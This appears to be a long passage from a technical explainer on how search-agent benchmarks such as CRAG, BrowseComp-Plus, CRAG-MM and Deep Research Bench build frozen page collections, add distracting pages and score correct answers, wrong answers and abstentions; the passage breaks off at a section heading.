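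The loss is large enough to affect the scores. GPT-5's best result, 70.1%, is about 582 correct answers out of 830. On all 1,266 questions, its score would be 46% if it got all 436 lost questions wrong and 80% if it got them all right. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows why scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. Testing an agent with live search on both the 830 remaining questions and the 436 lost ones would show how much easier the remaining ones are.

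### Tasks from client work

Many questions that people pay researchers to answer have no short, agreed answer. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Bench*, built a test of 89 such tasks at FutureSearch, a startup that does research for clients. About 40% of the tasks come from that work, which means that analysts had already worked out the answers for a real purpose. The tasks are of eight types:

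- finding a published number, such as the total of a certain class of medical device recalls
- finding a dataset
- tracing a claim to its original source
- judging how likely a claim is to be true
- deriving a number that nobody has published
- gathering evidence on a subject
- listing all the cases that fit a description, such as working satellites hit in accidental collisions
- compiling a dataset

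Another 25% or so of the tasks use detailed research already published online by organisations such as Epoch AI and Deloitte. Bosse and colleagues block the page with the published answer, so the agent has to reach the same conclusion from other sources. This provides a carefully researched answer with little work, although an agent could still find the conclusion repeated on another site. They could not block pages inside commercial products such as OpenAI's Deep Research, so they left these tasks out when testing those products. They invented the remaining 35% or so of the tasks and consider them representative of real research, except perhaps one related to Pokémon.

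Some reference answers are matters of judgement. For the claim that a typical ChatGPT query uses at least ten times as much energy as a Google search, the reference is a probability chosen by human analysts. The further an agent's estimate is from theirs, the more points it loses, even if its estimate is better. Bosse and colleagues estimate that a perfect agent would score roughly 0.8 out of 1, because of this subjectivity, possible errors in the answers and the use of language models in grading. The best agent they tested scored 0.51, so it was closer to the practical maximum than the raw score suggests.

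Bosse and colleagues published only eight sample tasks, to keep the answers out of training data and search results. Outsiders therefore can't check the other 81 the way competitors checked CRAG when they found the mistake about Meta's earnings call.

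## Building the page collection and the search interface

After settling the questions and answers, test builders choose which pages to store and how systems can access them. CRAG gives a system web pages along with each question. Most other benchmarks with frozen collections require the system to search, then return anything from a short extract to the full text of a page.

### CRAG's stored pages and 38 functions

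Yang and colleagues collected CRAG's web pages by sending each question, word for word, to the Brave Search API. For every result, they stored the title, URL, date of last change, full HTML and snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows under a link. Full pages take up far more space than snippets, but including them raised the share of questions whose answer was in the stored text by about 20%. Each system also has to separate the article from the menus and scripts around it.

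Yang and colleagues ran each CRAG search in advance, and they acknowledge that CRAG therefore does not test searching. They suggest that researchers who want to test it could pool all the pages into one collection.

The version of CRAG with five pages per question also hides most of the search engine's ranking. According to the dataset notes on AIcrowd, the organisers picked the five pages at random from the top ten, so the best result may not be among them.

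CRAG's 38 mock API functions query its knowledge graph, which has more than 30 irrelevant entries for each relevant one. Half of the functions concern music and only three concern sport, although CRAG has more questions about sport than about music. Those three cover only soccer and NBA basketball, so no sports function helps with tennis questions, such as the one about the 2017 grand slam winner.

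The question "What's Costco's stock price today?", with a query time of 5 March 2024, shows how a system can use the functions:

1. A small language model reads the question and the query time and extracts the subject (finance), the company (Costco) and the quantity wanted (price). In the baseline systems, its instructions tell it to use the query time if the question gives no date.
2. The system calls `finance_get_ticker_by_name` with the company's name and gets its stock market symbol, COST.
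3. It calls `finance_get_price_history` with that symbol and gets the stored prices.
4. The language model that writes the answer receives these prices in its prompt and has to pick out the one for 5 March.

The last step can go wrong because the price function accepts only a symbol and can't return the price for a single date. Yang and colleagues' baselines add the results of every applicable function to the prompt until the space reserved for those results is full. GPT-4 Turbo gets 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for this. A long price history could fill that space before the right date appears.

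These calls use stored share prices rather than a real stock exchange, so Costco's later prices can't change the reply. A copy of the project's code on uithub lists a database file of detailed share prices beside the finance functions. The code also includes a file named `fast_bm25.py`, which suggests that the functions for finding an entity by name match words.

Adding the functions to five web pages raised GPT-4 Turbo's correct answers from 35.9% to 41.3% and lowered its wrong ones from 28.2% to 25.1%. Yang and colleagues attribute this improvement to the graph's short, precise facts. With the functions and 50 pages instead of five, correct answers rose to 43.6%, but wrong ones also rose, to 30.1%. The effect of the extra pages alone is unclear because the version with 50 pages also keeps Brave's ranking.

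### Searching 100,195 documents

BrowseComp-Plus pools its documents into a single collection, and the agent isn't told which ones belong to which question. Chen and colleagues extracted the main text of each page with the program Trafilatura, so agents don't have to clean up HTML as CRAG's systems do. However, the extraction loses most non-text content, such as interactive charts and video.

The search tool returns five documents per query and shows only the first 512 tokens of each, or roughly 400 words. The average document has about 5,200 words. Chen and colleagues cut the documents to save money, since five average documents at full length would add about 26,000 words to the prompt after every search, and some agents search many times per question.

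To measure the effect of cutting documents to 512 tokens, they checked how far into a document the answer appears. For 86.5% of the questions, the first 512 tokens of at least one gold document contain the answer. On the other 13.5%, or about 112 questions, an agent could find every gold document and still not see the answer. It would have to infer the answer from other text or remember it from training.

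The full effect is probably worse, because this check covers only the answer, not the clues that lead to it. In the question about the bread-making paper, an agent also has to confirm that one author has a PhD, which a researcher's web page might mention only at the bottom, under "Education".

Chen and colleagues then gave two models a second tool that returns a whole document. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.42% to 43.61%, or about 68 more correct answers. It read an average of 1.85 full documents per question, and its average number of searches rose from 8.67 to 10.03. The weaker Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, improved only from 10.36% to 11.69%. It rarely used the tool, opening a full document about once every four questions.

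Two scores on BrowseComp-Plus are therefore comparable only if both agents had the second tool or neither did. Even with the tool, GPT-4.1 scored about 50 points below the 93.49% it reached when Chen and colleagues gave it all the evidence documents, so the cut is not the main reason for its low score.

A collection of about 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web, and a larger one might change the results. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding educational web pages from a public dataset, for a total of 9,771,311 documents. With an embedding retriever, accuracy fell from 10.36% to 7.11% for Qwen3-32B and from 10.36% to 8.33% for Search-R1, a model trained to search. With BM25, Search-R1's accuracy rose slightly, from 3.86% to 4.72%.

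BM25 gives more weight to rare words, and Chen and colleagues think the larger collection improved its estimate of which words are rare. They conclude that the small collection is sufficient because the embedding retriever still outperformed BM25. But both agents answered few questions correctly at either size, so the test is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would perform with 100 times as many documents.

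### Text queries and photographs

CRAG-MM's collection has about 800,000 web pages. An annotator had written a search query for each question, such as "who wrote the Martian" for a photograph of the book and the question "who wrote this book". Wang and colleagues sent that query and some deliberately less useful ones to Brave, kept up to 50 pages per question, and pooled the pages for all the questions.

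The full text of each page, rather than only the start, is divided into chunks of 512 tokens, for a total of 2.7 million chunks. The search interface compares a query's embedding with those of the chunks and returns the pages containing the closest ones. A fact near the end of a long page can therefore still match a query.

A system can send text or an image, and the interface chooses the matching index. In one of Wang and colleagues' sample calls, the query is a photograph of a New York skyscraper. The reply identifies the building as 8 Spruce Street, with a similarity score of 0.91, and lists facts such as its architect, Frank Gehry, and its 76 floors. In another sample, the query is "What to know about Andrew Cuomo?" and the top result, with a score of 0.57, is a chunk of the Wikipedia article on his father, Mario Cuomo. A model using this chunk could mistakenly attribute the father's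 speeches to the son.

The image index holds 68,000 pictures of 26,000 entities, each with facts attached. Wang and colleagues removed the photographs used in the questions, because a user's own photo would not be in a real search engine's index, so a system has to recognise a building or a car from other pictures of it.

Image search alone improved accuracy only slightly. GPT-5 mini answered 37.4% of the single questions correctly without search, 39.3% with image search and 48.7% with both image and web search. Image search may still have helped in the last case, because the system used the image search results to rewrite the question as a web query.

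The organisers have since revised both the collection and the interface. The CRAG-MM 2025 Challenge page on Hugging Face lists separate version numbers for the dataset, the web index and the interface, and the web index went from version 0.4 to 0.6 between two releases. Anyone trying to reproduce a score needs all three numbers. The page also has separate web indexes for the validation and public test questions, so a system that uses one of them probably searches fewer than 800,000 pages.

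### Collections not built around the questions

Chen et al. and Wang et al. collected pages for particular questions. Using a general crawl avoids this work and gives a more natural mix of pages, but someone still has to identify the relevant ones. *RAVine* (Xu, Long et al., 2025), a benchmark for agents that write long answers, solved this by reusing an existing collection, MS MARCO V2.1. The collection has 10,960,555 pages from Microsoft's Bing, and human assessors had already marked relevant passages for the 84 test questions.

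RAVine gives an agent a search tool, which takes a query and returns the best-matching pages, and a fetch tool, which takes a web address and returns the page's content. Xu and colleagues chose the embedding model behind the search tool by comparing several on questions from earlier years. They also built a BM25 index to check whether their results depended on the retriever.

DeepResearchGym offers the same two operations, `/search` and `/fetch`, for both of its web crawls. The older crawl, the English part of ClueWeb22-B, consists of frequently visited pages, including Wikipedia and major news sites. The newer one, FineWeb, has more than 180 million documents but is less carefully selected. Ning and colleagues let anyone use FineWeb immediately, but ClueWeb22 requires a signed research licence.

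Comparing a query with every document would take too long at this size, so Ning and colleagues use DiskANN, a program for approximate nearest-neighbour search. It links each document to others with similar embeddings. A search starts at one document and follows the links towards documents closer to the query, keeping a list of the closest ones found. A longer list makes the search slower but more thorough. Ning and colleagues also divide each crawl into parts of up to 25 million documents, search the parts at the same time and merge the results.

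This method sometimes misses documents that a full comparison would find. In tests that requested 100 results, a list of 100 candidates recovered 88.7% of the true top 100, and a list of 500 recovered 94.4%. The missing documents made almost no difference to relevance, which Ning and colleagues measured using the pages that Bing users had clicked on after similar searches. The top 100 results contained 78.1% of these pages with the shorter list and 78.4% with the longer one.

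By default, the candidate list is five times as long as the number of results requested, so an agent that asks for ten results gets a search with only 50 candidates. Ning and colleagues' published measurements start at 100, and the loss at 50 could be larger than they report. Anyone who runs the system locally can lengthen the list, but this slows the search somewhat. The hosted service answers a search in under half a second and usually returns a stored page in about a tenth of a second.

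### Frozen pages behind a live search

Bosse and colleagues wanted the agents in Deep Research Bench to have something very close to Google, so their search tool, RetroSearch, still uses it. When an agent sends a query, RetroSearch does the following:

1. It runs the query on live Google results, which it buys from a company called Serper.
2. It looks for a stored copy of each page, first in its own database and then in other archives such as Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
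3. It removes every result that has no stored copy.
4. A small language model writes a new snippet from the first 5,096 characters of each remaining page.
5. It returns the results in Google's format.

The new snippets are necessary because Google's own might quote a newer version of the page than the stored one. A second tool lets the agent read a page from the results. It returns up to 65,536 characters, about twice the length of the average BrowseComp-Plus document, so agents usually get the whole page.

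RetroSearch therefore returns frozen pages in the order of Google's live ranking. If new pages push an old one out of Google's results, RetroSearch can no longer return the old page for that query, even though it still has the copy. A page might also rank highly today because later events proved it right, which would help an agent that reads the top results first. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge this leak of later information and assume its effect is small, but they had not yet measured it.

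They collected all their results within two months, which limits the drift between the models in that comparison, but not for a model added to the leaderboard a year later. RetroSearch also depends on a supplier of Google results, so unlike the other collections, it could stop working if that supplier closed.

To fill the database, Bosse and colleagues run many searches for each task. For a list of notable cybersecurity incidents, their program first reads about the subject, then follows broad strategies, such as looking for major ransomware attacks or annual security reports, and expands each into further searches. They avoided using an agent because it might collect the pages that similar agents tend to look for, which would make the test easier for those agents. Chen and colleagues used o3 to collect pages, which carries this risk.

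This gives agents far more pages than CRAG does. Tasks that require finding only a single published number have a median of 15,284 stored pages, and tasks that require gathering evidence on a subject have a median of 110,946. Agents can also read pages saved for other tasks. The archives are less helpful than their size suggests because most news sites block Common Crawl's crawler.

### Invented pages

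A builder can also invent both the facts and the pages. In *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) created a knowledge graph of about 3,600 fictional entities and had a language model write an encyclopedia-style page about each one. The questions follow links in the graph, as CRAG's multi-hop questions do. An agent can search the pages and open them by address.

To make sure an agent can find what it needs, they wrote 15 search queries for each link between two entities and kept the link only if at least five of the queries retrieved the page about the second entity. This filter guarantees that the questions are answerable, and no model can have learned the answers in training. But the filter also removes hard-to-find facts, which are a common reason for wrong answers on the real web.

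Zhang and colleagues built SearchGym mainly to train agents, which takes far more searches than testing them. They estimate that one pass through 30,000 training questions would need about 720,000 searches. They also set aside 642 questions for testing.

ZeroSearch, another training method, stores no pages and has a language model write the search results. Zhang and colleagues consider this often insufficient for questions that need a long chain of searches. ZeroSearch competes with their own method, but their concern is reasonable, because the invented results have to agree with one another across the chain and no underlying set of facts keeps them consistent.

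### Estimating whether the answer is there

Builders who use real pages need to know how often the collection contains the answer. Checking every page by hand is impractical for CRAG, where a single question can have 50 pages. Yang and colleagues first checked whether the stored results included the page where the annotator had found the answer. If that page was missing, they gave Llama 3 70B the question, the reference answer and the stored text, and asked whether the text was sufficient to answer the question.

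Both steps can produce errors. The first counts a page by its address, even if the stored copy lacks the relevant passage. In the second, the language model already has the answer and may accept a page that mentions the answer without supporting it. For the question about Ang Lee's film, it might accept a page that names Will Smith but doesn't connect him with *Gemini Man*. CRAG's recall figures are therefore estimates, whereas for BrowseComp-Plus, people confirmed that the collection contains the evidence for every question.

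The figures for different benchmarks also measure different things:

| Collection | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CRAG, top five pages | Questions whose answer is in the pages | 69% |
| CRAG, all 50 pages | Questions whose answer is in the pages | 85% |
| CRAG-MM, top 50 web results | Questions whose answer is in the results | 89% |
| CRAG-MM, whole image index | Entities that the index includes | 93% |
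| CRAG-MM, search with the whole photo | Entities that the search finds | 52% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, first 512 tokens | Questions whose answer is visible in a gold document | 86.5% |
| DeepResearchGym, top 100 results | Clicked pages that the search returns | 78% |

In CRAG, the first five pages contain the answer to 69% of the questions, and the other 45 add only 16 percentage points. The figure is probably somewhat lower for the version with five pages, because the organisers drew those pages at random from the top ten, and lower-ranked pages are less likely to contain the answer.

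CRAG-MM's 89% for web search may also overstate how often a system will find the right page. Wang and colleagues built the collection from the annotators' well-written queries, but a system has to write its own. If its query names the wrong car, the search may not return the right page even when the collection contains it.

The image index includes 93% of the entities in the questions, but a search with the whole photograph finds only 52%. Many of the photos come from smart glasses, and the object in question can be small, blurred or partly hidden. When Wang and colleagues cropped the photos by hand to show only the object, the figure rose to 58%. The remaining gap of about 35 points comes from failing to match the object to its picture in the index, so adding more entities could not close it.

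### Why some answers should be missing

A page collection that contains every answer can't test whether a system notices when one is missing, and real searches often fail to find the answer. Yang and colleagues say that answer coverage of 69% for the top five pages is similar to what they see when they develop such systems. They regard the gaps as useful because they show whether a system replies "I don't know" or makes something up.

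BrowseComp-Plus is less suitable for this purpose because its collection contains the evidence for every question, so an agent that abstains has always missed or misread something. Complete coverage does make failures easier to interpret, though. In CRAG, by contrast, a wrong answer may concern a fact that was never in the pages, and a system using only the web pages could answer at most about 85% of the questions.

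A builder can get both benefits by recording whether each question's answer is in the collection and scoring the two groups of questions separately. A wrong reply points to a failure in searching or reading if the answer is in the collection. If it isn't, the system should have abstained.

The overall abstention rate can't replace these records. With five pages per question, GPT-4 Turbo abstained on 35.9% of CRAG's questions, close to the roughly 31% whose answers were missing from the top five pages. Despite these similar rates, it answered more than a quarter of the questions wrongly. Without a record for each question, nobody can tell how many of its abstentions were on questions that the pages could have answered.

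## Adding misleading and irrelevant pages

Real searches return many pages that don't help, so builders of frozen collections include some on purpose. Without them, a test would be too easy. GPT-4.1 did far better on BrowseComp-Plus when Chen and colleagues gave it only the evidence documents than when it had to search for them. Some pages mislead a model far more than others, so the kind of page matters as well as the number.

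### Five kinds of unhelpful page

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of passage that lack the answer. A random passage is unrelated to the question, and a distracting passage is about a closely related subject. If someone asks what colour Napoleon's horse was, a passage about the colour of his first wife's horse is distracting.

Distracting pages can mislead in several ways, and each way tests a different ability. Suppose someone asks what a 2024 Volkswagen Tiguan costs, as in one of CRAG-MM's questions:

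| Kind of page | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A history of Android versions | Finding the answer in a longer prompt |
| Related, without the answer | A review of the Tiguan that gives no price | Abstaining instead of guessing |
| Near-match | The price of a Toyota RAV4 | Telling similar things apart |
| Outdated | A Tiguan price list from before a price change | Using dates and the query time |
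| Contradicting the truth | A page with the wrong price for the right car | Weighing sources against each other |

The same page can belong to different categories for different questions. A price list from January 2024 is good evidence for a question asked that month, but it may be outdated for the same question asked in June.

A page that contradicts the truth is a fair test only if the system can retrieve evidence that the page is wrong, such as a later correction. If a collection contained only the mistaken reports about the cast of *Gold Mountain*, a system that repeated them would lose points for relying on the only evidence it had. Pages written to deceive search systems are mainly a problem for tests on the live web.

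### Searching for the wrong car

Wang and colleagues collected misleading pages for CRAG-MM by running poor searches on purpose. For the question "how much is this vehicle?" and a photograph of the Tiguan, the method uses three kinds of query:

1. The right query asks how much the 2024 Volkswagen Tiguan costs.
2. A second query contains only the car's name, so it can also return reviews and specifications that don't give the price.
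3. A third names a similar car, the Toyota RAV4, and can return prices for the wrong vehicle.

The collection contains up to 20 results per query, pooled across all the questions. A system that mistakes the Tiguan in the photograph for a RAV4 can therefore find a plausible price and give a wrong answer. If the collection had contained only pages about the Tiguan, the same mistake might have led the system to abstain.

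For web search, Wang and colleagues give a 1:2 ratio of relevant to irrelevant material. One good query and two poor ones would produce about that ratio, although a poor query, such as the car's name alone, will sometimes find the price too.

For image search, the ratio is 1:20. For each photograph used to build the image index, the researchers added up to 30 hard negatives (pictures that look similar but show something else). They also added more pictures of the things shown in those look-alikes.

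Poor search results don't always lead to more hallucination. When Llama 3.2 90B could use the image search, its wrong answers fell from 32.8% to 15.6%, and its correct answers fell from 28.2% to 13.5%. It abstained on 71.0% of the questions, up from 39.1%. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the test without the look-alikes, so it is unknown how much the look-alikes contributed to these changes.

### Similar names in CRAG

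CRAG's knowledge graph contains the facts behind the questions, randomly chosen entities of the same types, and hard negatives, which are entities with similar names. A random film is unlikely to mislead a system that already has the right title. For a question about "phantom of the opera", the entry "phantom" is more likely to mislead the system, because a search by name could return it and the system would then have to distinguish the two works.

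Yang and colleagues report that the graph's signal-to-noise ratio is less than 1/30. If this counts entities, fewer than about 87,000 of the 2.6 million are relevant to any question. But the ratio describes the whole graph, and a system receives only the replies to its own calls. A request for Costco's share prices returns the same data no matter how many other companies the graph contains.

The ratio doesn't apply to CRAG's web pages either. Yang and colleagues added no misleading pages to those, so every unhelpful page came from Brave's results for the question itself.

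### Pages that fit part of the question

For BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o split each question into simpler queries, about seven on average. They sent each query to Google through SerpApi, which returned up to 100 results, and saved the pages they could scrape.

Searching for each clue separately produces pages that fit one clue but not the others. For the question about the bread-making paper, one query might be for research on culinary traditions and another for assistant professors in West Bengal. The results could include food research by the wrong authors and professors who have never written about food. An agent that checks only one clue could easily choose the wrong paper.

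Seven queries could return 700 results, but the average question has only 76.28 negatives, presumably because many results were duplicates or pages that could not be scraped. Questions have an average of 6.1 evidence documents, so there are about 12 negatives per evidence document. An agent searches the full collection, which has about 16,000 documents for every evidence document that a question needs.

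The evidence and negatives for the 830 questions total about 68,000 documents. The other 32,000 or so probably come from the 436 BrowseComp questions that Chen and colleagues dropped, which would have contributed about 33,000 negatives at the same number per question. Most of those pages are probably irrelevant to the remaining questions.

### Outdated, one-sided and inaccurate pages

None of these methods specifically searches for outdated or inaccurate pages. Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026) label such pages in *DR³-Eval*, a benchmark for agents that write research reports. Each of its 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, starts with files that volunteers supplied. One task includes a video about China's high-speed railways, plus maps of the Chinese and Japanese networks.

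Each task has its own frozen collection. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the files, suggests ten search keywords and sorts them into two groups. "Signal" keywords lead towards the evidence, while "noise" keywords concern the same theme but lead elsewhere. Xie and colleagues retrieve up to 100 web results for each keyword and sort the pages into three types:

- Supportive pages come from signal keywords and contain the evidence, which people have checked.
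- Distractor pages also come from signal keywords but are outdated, one-sided or inaccurate.
- Noise pages come from noise keywords, so they are usually closer to the subject than the random passages in *The Power of Noise*.

The question is written last, from the supportive pages, so the collection is certain to contain what the agent needs. Each task's collection comes in five sizes, from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, and the largest averages 465.5 pages. Every size includes all the supportive pages, so missing evidence can't explain why an agent does worse on a larger collection. The number of distractors grows in proportion to the size, and noise pages fill the remaining space.

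### How much misleading pages change the answers

Cuconasu and colleagues gave a model the passage containing the answer, then added distracting passages to measure their effect. They used 10,000 questions from Natural Questions and 100-word passages from Wikipedia. With only the answer passage, Llama 2 7B answered 56.4% of the questions correctly. Adding one distracting passage reduced this to 42.8%, and adding 18 reduced it to 37.8%. In those tests, the answer passage was next to the question. When it was in the middle of the 18 distracting passages, accuracy fell to 18.0%.

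Random passages seemed to help. Adding 14 of them raised Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 58.6%. In a more realistic test with four retrieved passages, adding 15 random ones raised it from 18.7% to 25.3%, a relative gain of about 35%. If this effect were general, padding a collection with random pages could make a test easier.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the result but traced most of it to the prompt and the limit on output. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens, and the software cut off every answer after 15. With only the right passage, the newer Llama 3 8B scored 14.6%, largely because it wrote placeholder text such as blank lines to be filled in. Adding 12 random passages raised its score to 68.7%, apparently by making placeholders less common rather than by making the evidence clearer.

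Mazuryk and colleagues then used the models' normal chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the instruction to keep answers under five. Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the right passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages added. Across five models, the random passages lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points. With another wording of the prompt, one model gained 2.2 points and another lost 5.0. Random pages therefore seem to have a small effect that depends on the prompt.

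They also reproduced the harm from distracting passages, but only with the original prompt and output limit. Some of the 14-point drop from a single passage could come from the same problems. Better evidence for this harm comes from Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, who tested seven newer models. They first scored how distracting each passage was. They gave a model the question and one irrelevant passage, told it to abstain if the passage lacked the answer, and calculated:

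distracting effect = 1 − probability that the model abstains

A passage scores 0.9 if the model has a 10% chance of abstaining. A high score can mean either that the passage misled the model or that the model ignored the instruction and answered from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question.

They then put an irrelevant passage beside the right one and averaged the results over both orders. "Weak" passages had a distracting effect below 0.2 and "hard" ones an effect above 0.8. Accuracy for four of the seven models was as follows:

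| Model | Right passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% |

Adding one hard passage lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points, depending on the model. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, did only slightly better than the version with 8 billion. These experiments count both abstentions and wrong answers as failures, so they don't show how much of the drop was hallucination.

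In one example, the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting one mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* but called the connection a misconception. Falcon-3-3B still answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". The passage had a distracting effect of 1.0 for that model and only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B, although the same passages generally distracted all the models.

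*Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) found that passages that each lead a model to the right answer on their own can lead it to a wrong one when it reads them together. Scoring each page separately, as Amiraz and colleagues do, can't detect this.

In *DR³-Eval*, by contrast, agents searched for their own pages, and larger collections mainly made them miss information, with no consistent effect on unsupported claims. As the collections grew from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens, the share of required findings from the web pages that Claude Sonnet 4 included in its reports fell from 55.3% to 41.8%. The share of its claims that the cited source supported fell less, from 87.0% to 82.1%. For GPT-4.1, the share of supported claims rose slightly, from 56.4% to 58.8%.

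Larger collections contain more noise pages as well as more distractors, so those results can't separate their effects. Xie and colleagues therefore removed the distractors from 20 tasks, and every model they tested improved. The sample is small and stronger models have appeared since, so the size of the effect on current agents is uncertain.

### Pages that contain the answer after all

The searches used to find misleading pages can also return pages that contain the correct answer. A page comparing the Tiguan with the RAV4 could turn up in the search for the wrong car and still give the right price. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that BrowseComp-Plus may also contain useful pages that aren't labelled as such.

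An agent that finds the answer on a page not labelled as containing it still gets credit for a correct answer, but its measured retrieval recall will be too low. The error is more serious if the builder has recorded that the collection lacks the answer, because an agent that finds it will seem to have answered from memory when it should have abstained.

When Chen and colleagues added more than nine million educational web pages to their collection, the share of evidence documents that their best embedding retriever found in its top 100 results fell from 47.7% to 37.6%. Nobody had labelled the added pages, so they all counted as irrelevant, and the drop may overstate the loss if some of them were useful. But the agents using that retriever also answered fewer questions correctly, so the new pages evidently did not make up for the evidence they displaced.

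Before treating passages as distractors, Amiraz and colleagues discard any that contain the answer word for word. They also discard any that a language model, trained to assess whether one text implies another, judges to support the answer.

The filter removes passages that mention the right name in an unrelated context, although these could be useful distractors. It might also miss an answer that is only implied. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the answer is that an author has seven publications, and the evidence is a web page that lists them without giving the number. A person can count them, but an automatic filter might keep the page as a distractor.

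Another approach is to search for pages that are close to the question but far from the answer. Amiraz and colleagues do this by subtracting a multiple of the answer's embedding from the question's:

new query = question embedding − λ × answer embedding

A larger λ pushes the search further from the answer, and λ = 1 worked best in the tests. However, the passages this search found were among the least distracting of any method tried, so a builder who avoids the answer this way may also miss the most misleading pages.

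Xie and colleagues removed all the supportive pages to check whether the other pages contained answers. Agents then scored about the same as they did with no collection, so the remaining pages probably contained little useful evidence. Builders of other collections could run the same check, and then read any unlabelled page that an agent cites for a correct answer.

### Distractors that defeat only one retriever

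A builder can find hard negatives by running one retriever and keeping its highest-ranked wrong results, but this puts that retriever at a disadvantage. BM25 tends to confuse pages that share words, while an embedding retriever tends to confuse pages with similar meanings. If the builder collects only BM25's mistakes, an embedding retriever may look better than it is.

BrowseComp-Plus partly avoids this problem because its negatives come from Google, which was not one of the retrievers Chen and colleagues tested on the frozen collection. CRAG-MM's image index might have the problem. The index compares pictures with an image model called CLIP, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the look-alikes. If they also chose them with CLIP, the collection would be full of the pictures that CLIP confuses most, and a system with its own image model could have an unfair advantage.

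The choice of retriever can also change how agents compare. Xie and colleagues measured the share of necessary documents that each agent cited. With OpenAI's embedding model, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 36.2%, a gap of about 13 points. With an embedding model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap was less than two points. A test with only one retriever can therefore be misleading, although these results don't prove that the distractors favoured either retriever.

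Distractors still reduce accuracy when a different retriever selects them. Cuconasu and colleagues repeated their test with ADORE, a retriever trained on hard negatives. One distracting passage from ADORE lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 40.7%, slightly below the 42.8% with the first retriever. Amiraz and colleagues found that reranking the results made the remaining irrelevant passages more distracting, presumably because those passages had to look relevant to both the retriever and the reranker.

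Builders can reduce the bias by combining distracting passages from several sources. Amiraz and colleagues compared passages found by several search methods with passages written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the invented passages described a hypothetical situation, some denied a false answer, and others presented a false answer as uncertain. Standard retrieval with reranking produced the most distracting passage more often than any other method, but another method did better for about 48% of questions.

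### Mixes unlike real search results

Even well-chosen distractors can make a test unrealistic if their proportions are wrong. No ordinary search engine would return 14 random Wikipedia passages beside one perfect result. Invented passages can also be unrealistic. The invented passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* names a false answer and then denies it, which few real pages do. A test full of such passages would measure how models handle an uncommon kind of text.

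Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of a ranking were more distracting than those further down. A test builder who picks irrelevant pages at random from the first 100 results will therefore tend to get less distracting ones than a user sees in the first five. CRAG has a milder form of this problem because it draws five pages at random from the top ten.

The right mix also depends on the product. A company whose assistant searches its own manuals may need many pages about similar models of the same machine, but few inaccurate news reports. It could estimate the proportions by labelling the results of a few hundred real searches. For a general web assistant, CRAG's unaltered search results are a better starting point than a fixed ratio. Testers can then use a second set with extra distractors to measure how quickly the answers get worse.

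## Scoring correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Testers usually score a system by its accuracy, the share of questions it got right. But accuracy gives no credit for either "I don't know" or an invented film cast, so it treats them as equal. CRAG instead uses a truthfulness score, which ranks a wrong answer below an abstention.

### Four labels

In CRAG's full version, people read each answer and give it one of four labels:

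| Label | Points | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | Correct, with nothing false in it |
| Acceptable | 0.5 | Useful, but with minor errors or gaps |
| Missing | 0 | "I don't know", an empty reply or a request to clarify the question |
| Incorrect | −1 | Wrong or irrelevant |

The truthfulness score is the average over all questions, usually written as a percentage. A system that always abstains scores 0.

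Yang and colleagues tell graders to separate acceptable answers from incorrect ones by considering whether a false detail could mislead users about what they asked. An answer that gives the right cast of *Gemini Man* but the wrong release year would probably be acceptable if the question was about the cast, and incorrect if it was about the year. Two people graded each answer and agreed 94% of the time, and a third settled the disagreements.

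Automatic grading merges "perfect" and "acceptable" into one label worth a full point, which leaves a simple formula:

truthfulness = share of right answers − share of wrong answers

The two versions can give different scores for the same answers. If 60% are perfect, 10% acceptable and 20% incorrect, the score is 45 with human grading and 50 with automatic grading.

Very different systems can also get similar scores, and a system that mostly abstains can outscore one that gets more answers right. FLAN-T5-XXL, an older Google model, abstained on 81.9% of CRAG's questions when it had no search results. It got 9.4% right and 8.7% wrong, for a score of 0.7. Llama 3 8B got 23.7% right but scored −10.1 because it got 33.8% wrong. Readers therefore need the correct, wrong and abstention rates as well as the score.

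### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of being right. With automatic grading, answering earns on average

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is above one half.

The threshold moves if a wrong answer costs λ points instead of one. The average gain from answering is then *p* − λ(1 − *p*), which is positive when

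*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

| Penalty λ | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 (CRAG) | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Put another way, λ is the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong one.

With human grading, the threshold is higher for an answer that can be "acceptable" at best. It earns half a point if it succeeds and still loses a full point if it fails, so it needs a two-thirds chance of success to score as well on average as abstaining.

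CRAG's baseline prompts instruct a model to reply "I don't know" if it is uncertain, but don't mention the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answers only when its confidence is at least 90% will abstain too often for CRAG's scoring, and one that answers at 20% confidence will guess too often. The score therefore depends partly on how the model interprets "uncertain".

### Why search lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score

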